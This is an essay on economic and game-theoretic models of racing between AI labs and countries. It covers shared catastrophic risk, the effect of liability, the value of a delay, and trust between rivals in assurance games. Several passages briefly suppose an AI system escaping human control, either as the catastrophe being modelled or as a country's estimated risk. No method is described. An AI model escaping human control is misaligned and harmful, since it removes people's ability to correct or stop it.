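Extra resources always make AGI arrive sooner. They also lower the chance of doom when there are fewer firms than the critical number, and raise it when there are more. With few firms, AGI's arrival is good for each of them on average, so bringing it closer raises *V*. A firm then has more to lose from a careless win and moves money into safety. With many firms, AGI's arrival is bad for each of them on average, so bringing it closer lowers *V* and gives a firm more reason to try to be the winner. Limiting access to computing power could therefore make a race between two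 labs more dangerous and a race between five a little safer.

A firm that commits to going slower can lead its rivals to slow down too. In the example, a safer rival raises *V* because losing to it is less dangerous, which reduces the pressure to win. Firms would respond similarly in an assurance game, but the example has only one equilibrium in which all firms behave alike, so trust alone would not move them to a safer one.

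#### Why two rivals might be the worst number

In an earlier model, from *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), each player chooses how loosely to restrict its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, but if any player goes beyond an unknown threshold, everyone suffers a catastrophe. The player with the loosest restrictions therefore determines the risk for all of them. Polborn found that the danger is greatest with two competitors and falls as more join.

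No player gains by being stricter than the least strict one, since doing so would weaken its own technology without making anyone safer. In equilibrium they all choose the same restrictions, and the player who most wants to win determines how strict these can be. In Polborn's numerical example, winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. If the contest strongly favours the strongest technology, the chance of catastrophe is 42 percent with two players, 32 percent with five and 21 percent with ten. If strength matters much less, the chances are 7, 4 and 3 percent.

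The number of players has the opposite effect here from the one in Armstrong and colleagues' model, because a careless loser can also cause the catastrophe. A player that cuts safety further than all its rivals raises the risk to itself whether or not it wins, and with more rivals, a little extra strength is less likely to decide the contest. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a lab's carelessness matters only if that lab wins, which becomes less likely as rivals join.

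AI labs that are behind still release powerful systems, which supports Polborn's assumption. But his result also requires that newcomers are no keener to win than existing labs and care more about avoiding catastrophe than about winning. The harm from one especially reckless newcomer could outweigh the benefit of having more competitors.

Like an assurance game, Polborn's game can have both a safer and a more dangerous equilibrium. It is always an equilibrium for every player to drop all restrictions, because a player that kept its own would lose strength and gain nothing. A more careful equilibrium also exists when the contest is not too decisive, but it disappears if even a slight advantage practically guarantees victory.

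### Does a shared loss deter anyone?

One might expect a sufficiently terrible disaster to frighten labs into waiting. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that it won't if both sides suffer the same loss whoever causes it. Two players know the value of AGI, *V*, and the probability π that it will be safe. Deploying it costs *I*, and a disaster costs each player *D*. If the winner takes everything, their expected payoffs are

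Going first: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Coming second: −(1 − π)*D*

The disaster term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a player compares them. Going first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however large *D* is.

Suppose π is 80 percent, *I* is 8 and *D* is 100. A player prefers going first to coming second if AGI is worth more than 10, but expects to gain from deploying it only if it is worth more than 35. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region". If AGI is worth 20, the expected payoff is −12 for going first and −20 for coming second, so a player that fears coming second goes first. A worse disaster widens the range in which players deploy at an expected loss. If *D* is 1,000, the lower limit stays at 10 but the upper limit rises to 260.

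A liability that only the first player pays doesn't cancel out. Tan calculates that a liability of 2*D* would make that player wait as long as a planner who cared about both players, which in this example means until AGI is worth 60. Giving the runner-up about 42 percent of the prize would have the same effect. No company could pay twice the cost of a global catastrophe, as Tan acknowledges, but smaller liabilities still help. A liability of 40 would raise the value at which players deploy from 10 to 20.

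Tan's subtraction compares deploying first with deploying second, and leaves out the possibility that neither player deploys yet. If AGI is worth 20 and both hold back, each gets 0 for now, which is better than −12. A player that trusts its rival to wait should wait too, and a larger *D* gives it more reason to. This makes the situation an assurance game. The disaster term cancels only for a player that is sure its rival is about to deploy.

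Tan accepts that the starting point matters. He contrasts his result with a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which both sides can stably hold back if the harm from losing control of AGI exceeds the advantage of being first. Their players are deciding whether to begin a race, whereas Tan assumes the rival is already racing. Fudenberg and Koh let firms change speed during the race and find that high enough risk rules out racing.

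Tan also says that a player's decision to wait has no effect on the chance of catastrophe, but this is true only if the other player deploys at the same moment whether or not the first one waits. In Tan's own equations, the chance that AGI is safe rises with the time spent on research. If that chance has reached 80 percent, doubling the research time would raise it to 96 percent. With AGI still worth 20, going first would then be worth 7.2 instead of −12, and coming second would mean a loss of 4 instead of 20.

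The cancellation also requires the two players to be equally safe. Suppose a lab thinks its own AGI would be safe with probability 85 percent and its rival's with probability 80 percent. Going first reduces the expected loss from disaster by 5, so the lab would deploy even if AGI were worth only 3.5. A larger *D* makes it hurry even more. If each lab believes it is the safer one, both will hurry, though at least one must be wrong. A lab that thought its rival was safer by the same margin would try to go first only if AGI were worth at least about 16.

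### Waiting for a rival's accident

A lab may also let its rival deploy first to learn from what happens. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can each deploy their AI in the first period or wait until the second. Deployment reveals whether a system is safe, and a firm can withdraw one that isn't. A firm that waits can run private tests, but these may be wrong. An unsafe system harms society, and the firm that deployed it pays for part of the harm.

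Suppose a safe system earns a firm 10 in each period, and an unsafe one costs it 30 in liability. Each system has a 30 percent chance of being unsafe, and because the firms use similar technology, either both systems are safe or neither is. Deploying for one period loses 2 on average. But a firm that deploys early learns whether its system is safe and continues only if it is, which earns 7 on average in the second period and brings its expected total to 5. If its rival deploys early instead, the firm can wait for the result and earn the same average of 7 without the initial loss.

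If the firms learn nothing from private tests and neither deploys early, neither will risk deploying later, and both get 0. Each firm therefore wants one of them to deploy early but would prefer the other to do it. This is a game of chicken, and competition can lead to less early deployment than would maximise the firms' joint profits.

A first-mover advantage can reverse the result. Suppose private tests are now perfectly accurate, so firms can learn what they need without deploying early. Suppose also that a firm that deploys early while its rival waits takes 3 of the rival's second-period profit if both systems are safe. If both firms wait and test, each expects a payoff of 7. If only one deploys early, it expects 7.1 and the other expects 4.9. If both deploy early, each expects 5. Deploying early is better for each firm whatever its rival does, so both do it and end up worse off than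 if both had waited.

In this model, when firms' technologies are similar, a firm learns more about its own system from a rival's accident, which encourages waiting. But a firm gains customers by going first only if both systems turn out to be safe, and that is more likely when the systems are alike. Choi and colleagues find that, overall, greater similarity makes a race to deploy too early more likely. In some cases, each firm deploys early only because it expects the other to, and would wait if it expected the other to wait.

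When the chance that a system is unsafe is low, the firms deploy too early. As that chance rises, they first rely too much on each other to deploy early, and then hold back as they would if they decided together. Danger deters firms in this model because the one that deploys bears the harm from its own accident. In Tan's model, by contrast, a disaster harms the firm that waits just as much.

Choi and colleagues also find that making a firm pay for all the harm it causes could make it wait too long, because it does not collect all the benefits of its product. A single firm's incentives match society's when it bears the same fraction of the harm as it receives of the benefit. If users gain twice as much as the firm profits, the firm should pay for a third of the harm. Tan gets a much larger liability because he counts the other player's losses, and because nobody outside the race gains from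 AGI in his model.

Learning from accidents works only if a lab hears about them and can still act on the lesson. Every lab can learn from a system that leaks private data, and its maker can withdraw it, but a system that escapes human control might leave no one a chance to apply the lesson. Tan argues that even a survivable disaster would not slow the race, because it would leave the winner's prize intact. But if a lab learns from a rival's accident that its own similar system would probably fail too, its expected prize shrinks.

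## How much of the race comes from shared danger rather than the prize?

Competing for the prize can make labs develop AI too fast, and so can the fact that others bear part of the risk. To tell how much each cause contributes, we have to work out how fast labs would go without it.

### What the labs share

In the commons theory of AI risk, the most important resource labs share is survival. An essay in Time compares AI developers to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person decides to sprint because someone else might sprint first, and less carefully.

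Labs also depend on the same public trust. If one lab's system caused a serious accident, voters and governments might turn against the whole industry, including labs that had been careful.

Safety knowledge, such as a reliable test for deception, is also shared, but one lab's use of it leaves no less for the others. Each lab has too little reason to produce it because the benefits spill over to other labs. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that labs publish more about how they automate their research, partly so that outside scientists can do better safety work.

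Survival and trust are more like a fishery. In Gordon's 1954 model, as *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) summarises it, boats with open access compete until they have used up all the surplus they could have kept by coordinating. But an overfished stock shrinks gradually and can recover, whereas labs might get no warning of a catastrophe and might not be able to recover from it.

A commons doesn't have to be open to everyone. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that Hardin's tragedy concerned open access, while Elinor Ostrom documented limited groups of users governing their own fisheries, forests and irrigation systems over long periods. There are few enough frontier labs to govern themselves this way, but most of the people at risk would be outside the group.

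Suppose there are three equal labs, and each can take a step that gains it 2, such as releasing a system before finishing its tests. Each such step creates danger that makes all three labs lose 1. A lab that takes the step alone comes out 1 ahead, so it takes it, and each of the others loses 1. If all three take the step, each gains 2 and loses 3, so all end up worse off. A company that owned all three labs would refuse to take even one such step, because it would gain 2 and lose 3.

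A bigger danger would stop even a selfish lab. If the step did 9 units of harm in total, each of the three labs would bear 3, and none would take the step to gain 2. Sharing the danger leads to too much risk only when a lab's gain is larger than its own share of the harm but smaller than the total harm.

The example doesn't explain why the step is worth 2. If most of that gain comes from taking rivals' customers, the race comes partly from the contest for the prize.

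### What a month of delay is worth

Gan built a model to separate the effect of shared danger from that of the prize. It covers a takeoff period, which starts when AI can automate the engineering work of AI research and ends when AI outperforms human scientists in every field. Each of three labs chooses what share of its computing power to use for making its systems more capable. At full speed, a lab uses 50 percent for this, 5 percent for safety research, and the rest to serve customers. The takeoff then lasts 18 months and has a 75 percent chance of ending in a catastrophe that wipes out every lab's value.

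The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals for regulation, uses the 18 months, the 75 percent and the three labs as example numbers.

In this model, a powerful system adds danger every month it is in use, and training a stronger one adds danger with each gain in capability. At the usual level of spending, each month of safety research lowers all later danger from both sources by about 8 percent.

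When labs slow down, they reach each level of capability with more safety knowledge, but they are also exposed to the risks at that level for longer. For labs at full speed, the extra knowledge from a month's delay is worth about 10.8 percent, and the extra exposure reduces that gain by about 2.6 percentage points. Gan calls the difference, about 8.3 percent, the value of a month.

These percentages refer to cumulative hazard, the sum of the hazard rate over the whole takeoff. A cumulative hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^−*H*, so a 75 percent chance corresponds to an *H* of 1.39. If all three labs delay by one month, *H* falls by 0.083 and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 73 percent. Each additional month of delay is worth less because there is less danger left to remove.

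### What a month costs a lab

A lab that delays on its own gets its rewards later. At Gan's discount rate of 3 percent a year, each month of delay reduces the value of those rewards by 0.25 percent.

A lab that delays also becomes less likely to win the prize. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by about 1.08, and a year's head start multiplies them by 2.5. The leader is still far from certain to win, since a lab a year ahead of two level rivals wins only 55 percent of the time. When all three labs are level, a month's delay lowers a lab's chance of winning from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, a relative fall of 5 percent. The prize makes up half of the lab's expected value, so the lab loses 2.5 percent of that value. Adding the loss from waiting itself brings the total to 2.75 percent.

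The lab's delay also makes a catastrophe less likely, but only by a third of 8.3 percent, because the other two labs create the rest of the danger. The delay protects its rivals equally, but the lab has no reason to count their benefit. Its own benefit is therefore about 2.75 percent, which only just makes up for what it loses by delaying, so it has no reason to go any slower.

In general, a lab accepts another month of delay only if the value of a month is at least

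*Nr* + *k*(*N* − 1)*p*

where *N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, *k* is how sensitive the prize is to arrival dates, and *p* is the prize's share of the industry's value. Gan calls this threshold the racing hurdle. With *N* = 3, *r* = 0.25 percent, *k* = 7.5 percent and *p* = ½, it has three parts:

| Part of the hurdle | Formula | Percent a month |
|---|---|---|
| **Discounting** | *r* | 0.25 |
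| **Hazard externality** | (*N* − 1)*r* | 0.50 |
| **Contest for the prize** | *k*(*N* − 1)*p* | 7.5 |

Under a common rule, all three labs delay together, so none loses ground and each gets the full 8.3 percent reduction in danger. The hurdle is then the discount rate of 0.25 percent, about one thirty-third of the racing hurdle.

The racing hurdle rises with the number of labs, from 5.0 percent with two to 8.3 percent with three and 10.6 percent with four. Two labs would spend 11 percent of their computing power on capability research, with a 53 percent chance of catastrophe. Four would spend 95 percent, the most the model allows, with an 81 percent chance of catastrophe. These figures assume that adding a lab doesn't by itself add danger. If it does, labs may spend less on capability research as their number grows, but the total risk still rises in the cases Gan calculates, which go up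 to five labs.

### Racing compared with a common rule

Gan also calculates what would happen if each of the two causes were removed separately. To remove the contest, he awards the prize by lottery, so speed doesn't affect who wins. To remove the hazard externality, he makes each lab take into account all the danger its own research adds.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
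|---|---|---|---|
| **Racing** | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| **No hazard externality** | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| **No contest** | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| **Common rule** | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Computing power doubles every six months in the model, so after 69 months it has grown almost 3,000-fold. The 0.06 percent spent on capability research is then more than the labs' entire supply at the start, so the research hasn't completely stopped. In the model, computing power keeps growing even if labs barely advance, but in reality investors might buy fewer chips for labs making slow progress.

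A delay of more than four years may also be impossible if labs in another country carry on. The AI Futures Project estimates that if American labs stopped, China would take about a year to catch up. In Gan's model, the best common rule that delays the end of the takeoff by no more than 12 months lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 47 percent.

### Which cause is to blame?

The chance of catastrophe is 69 percentage points higher under racing than under a common rule. Removing the contest for the prize lowers it from 75 to 12 percent, which closes 91 percent of that gap. Shared danger, the hazard externality, accounts for only the remaining 9 percent.

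Removing the hazard externality first changes the answer. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 75 to 33 percent, and removing the contest afterwards lowers it to 6 percent. In this order, the contest explains only 39 percent of the total drop. Its average share across the two orders is 65 percent.

The three-lab example shows why the order of the two changes matters. Suppose that 1.5 of the lab's gain of 2 comes from beating its rivals to the prize, and 0.5 from earning its own revenue sooner. Without the contest, the lab would gain 0.5 and lose 1, so it would not go ahead. If the contest remained but the lab bore the whole loss of 3, the gain of 2 would not be enough, and again it would not go ahead. Either change alone stops the lab, so the whole effect is attributed to whichever is made first.

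In Gan's model, the contest and the hazard externality multiply each other's effects, because a lab that counts only a third of the benefit of delay will wait only if that benefit is at least three times what the lab itself loses by waiting. The contest alone would add 2.5 percentage points a month to the hurdle and the hazard externality alone would add 0.5, but together they add 8. The other 5 points arise only when both are present, although the breakdown of the hurdle assigns them all to the contest.

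The contest matters less if the danger is lower. Gan repeats the calculation assuming a 25 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed, which a common rule would cut to about 4 percent.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Contest's share of the gap if removed first | If removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **75%** | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| **25%** | 69% | 20% | 44% |

At the lower level of danger, a month of delay is worth only 1.7 percent, so a much weaker contest is enough to explain why labs don't slow down. The hazard externality still adds 0.5 to the hurdle, and it now accounts for slightly more than half of the gap on average.

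### How reliable is the estimate?

Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability research, then calculates how strongly the prize would have to depend on a lab's lead to make them choose that. He doesn't measure how strongly customers and investors reward a lead, so any other reason for hurrying, such as national rivalry or a founder's impatience, counts as part of the contest. Still, the result shows that discounting and the hazard externality can't explain such a fast race by themselves if the danger is 75 percent and the labs know it.

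Labs may not believe the danger is so high. Surveys of AI researchers that Gan cites give median estimates of 5 to 10 percent for a catastrophe. In his model, if the danger at full speed is below about 12 percent, labs would spend at least half their computing power on capability research even if a lottery decided the prize. The gap between racing and a common rule would then come entirely from the hazard externality. The survey figures aren't directly comparable, because the model assumes a full-speed takeoff happens, which should make a catastrophe more likely. But a lab may race because it thinks the danger is small, so we can't tell from its speed how much it values the prize.

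The benefit of delay depends on how quickly safety research reduces danger. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) sets this rate using another of the AI Futures Project's example numbers, a guess that strict regulation could cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. He treats this cut as the effect of a 12-month pause, but says that nobody has measured how productive safety research is in these terms. If safety research achieved nothing, delay would only prolong exposure to the danger, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the labs.

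The length of the takeoff matters too. If it lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no level of contest makes labs spend exactly half of their computing power on capability research. At the contest's original strength, they spend 95 percent. But removing the contest first still closes 91 or 92 percent of the gap for takeoffs of 9 to 36 months.

Labs in this model can't choose how much safety research to do. When Gan raises every lab's safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the labs raise capability research from 50 to 75 percent, so the chance of catastrophe falls only to 54 percent. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, it falls to 4 percent. This suggests that safety requirements without a speed limit, like those in the White House accord of September 2026, would reduce the risk less than one might hope. But labs in the model lose nothing when they take computing power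 away from customers. Real labs need the revenue, so they might not speed up as much.

### Can one lab slow the race?

If one lab in Gan's model slows to the pace of the common rule, spending 0.06 percent on capability research, its two rivals cut their own spending from 50 to 35 percent. The restrained lab has practically dropped out, so each rival already has an almost even chance of the prize and gains slightly less from extra speed. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would achieve.

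Milder restraint gives a similar result. If one lab cuts its capability research to 10 percent, its rivals cut theirs to 46 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 68 percent. It would fall to 52 percent if all three labs cut theirs to 10 percent.

These figures understate the effect of restraint by one lab. A lab that slows to 0.06 percent on its own achieves about 40 percent of the reduction in cumulative hazard that a common rule would. The effect on the chance of catastrophe is smaller because the other two labs are dangerous enough to make a catastrophe likely by themselves.

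If all three labs promised to slow down together, each would gain by breaking the promise. At the pace set by the common rule, an extra month of delay is worth only 0.25 percent, but a racing lab needs it to be worth 8.3 percent before it will wait. This makes the situation a prisoner's dilemma, at least in a model where labs choose their speed once and can't respond to cheating.

### What if labs published everything?

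Gan finds that if all labs published their capability research immediately, they would slow to the pace of the common rule even without a speed limit. No lab could get ahead, so the contest would disappear.

Publication offsets the hazard externality by weakening each lab's incentive to do research. Suppose one of three labs does a little extra research. If it keeps the results secret, it finishes three days earlier. If it publishes them and all three labs work from the same pool of research, everyone finishes one day earlier. The added danger is the same in both cases, but the lab gets only a third of the benefit by publishing. Each lab still ignores the danger it creates for the others, but it also has less reason to do research that benefits them, and the two effects cancel out.

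In practice, a lab that publishes after a few months still has a head start for those months, and a lab that keeps some research private can use it to get ahead. Foreign rivals can also read whatever a lab publishes. The model also fixes the number of labs at three, although published research would make it easier for others to join the race.

The AI Futures Project proposes a more limited version, in which labs must spend a minimum share of their computing power on safety research and publish the results and most of the code. A lab that secretly used this computing power to improve its systems would be using its own resources on work that also benefited its competitors. A regulator could then check that a lab had published its work, which is easier than deciding whether the work counts as safety research. But labs might keep their best methods out of these experiments to avoid revealing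 them, which would make the results less useful.

The group recommends publishing all AI research only under an international agreement, because otherwise American labs would be giving their methods to China.

### Is the race too fast for society?

The common rule in Gan's model is the one that is best for the three labs alone. It would favour a faster pace if it also counted customers, who would wait longer for better systems, and a slower pace if it counted everyone outside the labs who would suffer in a catastrophe.

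In *What if we just…didn't build AGI?*, Sharpe (2025) argued that labs might privately agree that racing is madness, but none wants to hold back while others surge ahead. Matthew Barnett replied that this isn't a tragedy of the commons, because a lab's staff and investors would die in an extinction along with everyone else, whereas a factory can dump its waste on other people. The benefits of AI, such as higher incomes and medical breakthroughs, would also reach far beyond the lab that finishes first. Barnett thinks labs hurry because they disagree about the size of the risks and benefits. He compares their choice to a model by the economist Chad Jones, in which society weighs economic growth against the risk of extinction.

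A lab that shares in a loss bears only part of it, though. The lab in the three-lab example loses 1 along with its rivals and still takes the step. The gap between the lab's loss and the total loss is much larger when the victims include the public. If a lab is worth $1 trillion and each human life is valued at $1 million, an extra one percent chance of extinction costs the lab's owners $10 billion and humanity about $80 trillion. Damon Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) found that humanity might rationally accept a risk of a few percent, but that selfish actors would accept more, even if they valued their own survival.

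Barnett is right that the benefits also spill over, so a selfish lab could go too fast or too slow. With each month of delay, the labs lose 0.25 percent of what they would lose in a catastrophe. Their joint pace would be best for society only if that fraction were the same for the public.

Bostrom (2026) argues in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that delay is harmful, because about 170,000 people die every day and a sufficiently advanced AI might cure the diseases that kill most of them. He compares building such an AI to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. If the AI raised people's remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 1,400, launching it immediately would be better for the average person than never launching it, unless the chance that it would kill everyone was above 97 percent.

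Whether to wait a few years depends on how many people would die during the delay and how much it would lower the chance of extinction. At 170,000 deaths a day, about 5 million people die each month, or 0.06 percent of the world's population. Even if AI could prevent all of those deaths from the day it arrived, a month's delay would save lives on average as long as it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 0.06 percentage points. In Gan's baseline, moving from racing to a common rule would delay AI long enough for about 260 million people to die, or 3 percent of the population, but would lower the chance of catastrophe by 69 percentage points. If catastrophe means extinction, the delay is clearly worthwhile on those numbers. But if the chance of extinction at full speed were only 2 percent, more people would die during the same delay than it could save.

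Delaying AI means forgoing other benefits besides lives saved. Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, also emphasises greater prosperity for billions of people alive today. In Gan's paper on risk ceilings, customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received from AI services over five years under one policy that cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 8 percent. They lose only about 4 percent under another policy, but it relies on safety research being as productive as assumed in the baseline.

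When Bostrom allows for waiting, the best delay is usually between a few months and several years. Under many assumptions, he recommends developing the AI quickly and then pausing briefly before full deployment, because safety research goes fastest once researchers have the actual system to study. The AI Futures Project also thinks extra time is most valuable late in the process. In Gan's baseline, three-quarters of the danger at full speed falls in roughly the last three months. But the labs in his model have to choose one research share for the whole takeoff, so they can't be more cautious near the end. A rule that became stricter as systems grew more dangerous could probably achieve the same safety with less delay.

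A pause can also backfire. Bostrom warns that development might move to less careful groups, or that computing power might build up during the pause and make progress dangerously fast once it ended.

Bostrom's analysis counts only people who are already alive. Anyone who also gives weight to future generations should accept a longer delay, since extinction would prevent those generations from existing. Haggstrom, who is 58, rejects the case for speed in *Full speed ahead*, even though older people should gain most from it on Bostrom's account. He worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

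The pace is probably too fast if the danger is near 25 percent and safety research can reduce it within a few years. If the danger is only 1 or 2 percent, or extra time does little to reduce it, Barnett could be right that society has little to gain from a slower race. Labs that care about the public would also find it easier to slow down together. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms can sustain a safer pace under a wider range of conditions if they count even part of society's losses as their own.

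## When can rival labs sustain a slower pace?

In Gan's model, where labs can't respond to each other's cheating, they don't keep a promise to slow down together. But a lab that thinks racing is dangerous enough may prefer to hold back as long as its rivals do. If all the labs felt this way, they would need to trust each other, but they wouldn't need a regulator to punish cheating.

### How dangerous does the race have to be?

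*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an essay from August 2026, works out when rival labs can sustain a slower pace. Two labs each decide whether to build a very powerful AI or hold back. If neither builds, both get 0. If either builds, there is a chance *q* of a catastrophe in which each lab loses *d*. If the AI is safe, the lab that built it gains *W* and the other loses *W*. If both build, each is equally likely to finish first.

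A lab that builds while its rival holds back expects (1 − *q*)*W* − *qd*. It does better by holding back too if that number is below 0, which happens when

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *d*)

The threshold is 10 percent if a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1 percent if it is 99 times as bad. The table shows a lab's expected payoffs when *W* is 10 and *d* is 90.

| | 5% chance of catastrophe | 15% chance of catastrophe |
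|---|---|---|
| **Both hold back** | 0 | 0 |
| **It builds alone** | 5 | −5 |
| **Both build** | −4.5 | −13.5 |
| **It holds back alone** | −14 | −22 |

The labs are in a prisoner's dilemma at 5 percent but an assurance game at 15 percent, because a lab then does worse by building alone than if both hold back. In both cases, a lab that is sure its rival will build should build too, because *d* cancels out, as it does in Tan's model.

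The essay is a reply to the commentator Hunter Ash, who argued that nuclear deterrence doesn't apply to AI. A country can build nuclear weapons, leave them unused and retaliate if attacked, but a lab that holds back has nothing to retaliate with once its rival's AI is running. Ash concluded that deterrence fails unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50 percent. The formula gives a threshold of 50 percent only if a catastrophe is no worse than winning is good. Most people would say it is much worse, but a lab leader who hopes that AI will cure ageing might put a very high value on winning.

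The essay assumes that a lab that builds alone is certain to win. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) assumes instead that speed only improves a country's chances. Suppose arriving first is worth 100 and arriving second is worth 20. Two countries have even chances of arriving first if they are equally careful, but a country that accelerates alone has a 70 percent chance. Accelerating alone therefore adds 20 percentage points to its chance of an extra 80, which is worth 16. If acceleration by either country costs both more than 16 in added risk, they are in an assurance game. If accelerating alone raised the chance to only 55 percent, any cost above 4 would be enough. Restraint is therefore easier to sustain when speed has little effect on who wins, even if the prize is large.

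Below that threshold, the countries can still cooperate if each threatens to accelerate permanently once the other cheats. Suppose the added risk is equivalent to losing 10. Each period before AGI arrives, two careful countries earn 3 each, two accelerating countries earn 2 each, and one that accelerates alone earns 5. If AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving in each period, keeping the agreement is worth 87 and cheating is worth 72. If that chance is 90 percent, keeping the agreement is worth 60 and cheating is worth 65, because the race will probably end before any punishment starts. An agreement between labs could therefore hold for years and then fail when they think AGI is close.

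### How much trust does a lab need?

Even when restraint is an equilibrium, a lab has to decide whether to rely on it. If *p* is the probability that its rival holds back, the essay's payoffs imply that a lab should hold back only if

*p* > (1 − *q*)*W* / (*qd*)

The numerator is what a lab loses by holding back when its rival doesn't. If a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the formula gives these figures.

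| Chance of catastrophe | Confidence a lab needs in its rival |
|---|---|
| **10%** | 100% |
| **15%** | 63% |
| **18.2%** | 50% |
| **30%** | 26% |
| **50%** | 11% |

Game theorists call racing risk dominant in a game like this if it is the better choice for a lab that thinks its rival is equally likely to race or hold back. This is the case below 18.2 percent, although both labs would be better off if both held back. Between 10 and 18.2 percent, two labs could therefore both want a slower pace, know that an agreement would be stable, and still race because neither is confident enough that the other will hold back. Lab leaders' public support for pacing could raise that confidence, but only if rivals believe it.

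A lab that is more afraid of losing also needs to be more confident that its rival will hold back. This fear doesn't change the 10 percent threshold, as the essay points out, because nobody loses the race if both labs hold back. But if losing is three times as bad as winning is good, a lab facing a 15 percent chance of catastrophe would need to be 77 percent confident in its rival, instead of 63 percent.

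Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more optimistic about trust between countries. People who want the United States to race China to superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly every mental task) assume that it would let its owner overpower any other military. Katzke and Futerman reply that, if so, a rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished. They add that losing control of the system would threaten the country that built it, and that the few people in charge of it could overpower their own democracy. They conclude that the United States and China are in an assurance game, which they call a trust dilemma.

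In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, a country should cooperate if it thinks there is more than an 11 percent chance that its rival will. This supports their claim that verification could be far from perfect and still sustain cooperation.

Another example in the same paper gives the opposite result. In it, the United States thinks its own superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of escaping control. It also thinks there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one if it doesn't, and considers that just as bad as losing control of its own, so it builds. With these numbers, it would hold back only if it were more than 90 percent confident that China would too. This example leaves out the risks of war and of a seizure of power at home, so the argument that a little trust is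 enough depends heavily on those risks. Governments also have more reason than companies to worry about them.

*Against racing to AGI* also revises the payoffs of a prisoner's dilemma. It lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the winner may not be able to dominate anyone, and the value of racing together from 2 to 1, because a race is more dangerous than its supporters think. Mutual restraint is still worth 3, and holding back alone is worth 0. Racing alone is now no better than mutual restraint, so the paper concludes racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But with these payoffs, a country with any doubt about its rival should still race, since racing is just as good if the rival holds back and better if it doesn't. The paper cautions against relying much on the exact numbers, and notes that extinction may be much worse than a rival's victory. If so, racing alone would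 be worth less than 3, and a country could reasonably hold back despite some doubt about its rival.

The paper's other reply is that countries can affect what their rivals do. A country that races gives its rivals reason to think they must race too, so the fear of a race can be self-fulfilling. The political scientist Robert Jervis described a similar problem in *Cooperation under the Security Dilemma* (1978). As Abraham and colleagues summarise it, countries that arm for their own security often threaten others without meaning to, especially when nobody can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Labs have the same problem, because rivals can see that a lab has bought more chips but not whether it bought them to test its systems more thoroughly.

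Katzke and Futerman think that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI work, which would make an agreement easier to check. Inspectors are less likely to be able to do this at frontier labs, since the system that brings a lab closer to superintelligence may also be its next product. An inspector who could confirm that a lab was keeping its promise might also learn its trade secrets.

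### Pacing against a rising safety threshold

Labs can adjust how fast they develop AI over time. Fudenberg and Koh's September 2026 game models this with two firms, each of which chooses a speed between 0 and 1 and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total progress it has made. A safety threshold, representing the state of safety research and society's preparations, rises at a fixed speed *g* that is slower than racing.

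There is no risk of disaster while the more capable firm is at or below the threshold. Once it goes above, both firms face a common hazard, which can increase with that firm's distance above the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm that races moves at speed 1, and a firm that keeps pace with the threshold moves at speed *g*.

Each firm's profit grows with its own progress and shrinks with its rival's. Suppose a firm's own progress adds 2 to the growth rate of its profit and its rival's progress subtracts 1. A firm that races for one period while its rival stands still multiplies its profit by e², or about 7.4. If both race, the growth rate is 2 − 1 = 1, so each firm multiplies its profit by e, or about 2.7, per period.

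If the safety speed is one half, a pacing firm makes half a unit less progress per period than a racing one. When both firms pace, each gives up ½ × (2 − 1) = 0.5 in profit growth. When only one firm paces, it gives up ½ × 2 = 1.0, because its rival's progress still hurts it as much as before. These two losses are the cutoffs between the game's three regions.

| Hazard per period above the threshold | What the firms can sustain |
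|---|---|
| **Below 0.5** | Racing only |
| **0.5 to 1.0** | Racing or pacing |
| **Above 1.0** | Pacing only |

Suppose the hazard is 0.75 and firms discount the future at a rate of 3 per period. If both firms start at the threshold, pacing together is worth 0.40 times one period's current profit to each firm and racing together is worth 0.36 times, so both would prefer to pace. But if the firms are level and only one slows down, it avoids no danger, because its rival continues and takes both of them above the threshold.

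A firm with a small lead can avoid the danger for a while by staying at the threshold until its rival catches up. If the rival then starts pacing too, both firms are permanently safe. If the rival races past, the leader has traded its lead for a short period of safety. During that period it avoids a hazard of 0.75 but gives up 1.0 in profit growth, so it does better by racing from the start. Racing therefore remains an equilibrium, because slowing down benefits a firm only if its rival slows down in response. When the hazard is above 1.0, avoiding it for even a short period is worth more than the lost profit growth. A firm then gains by slowing down even if its rival never does, so racing is no longer an equilibrium.

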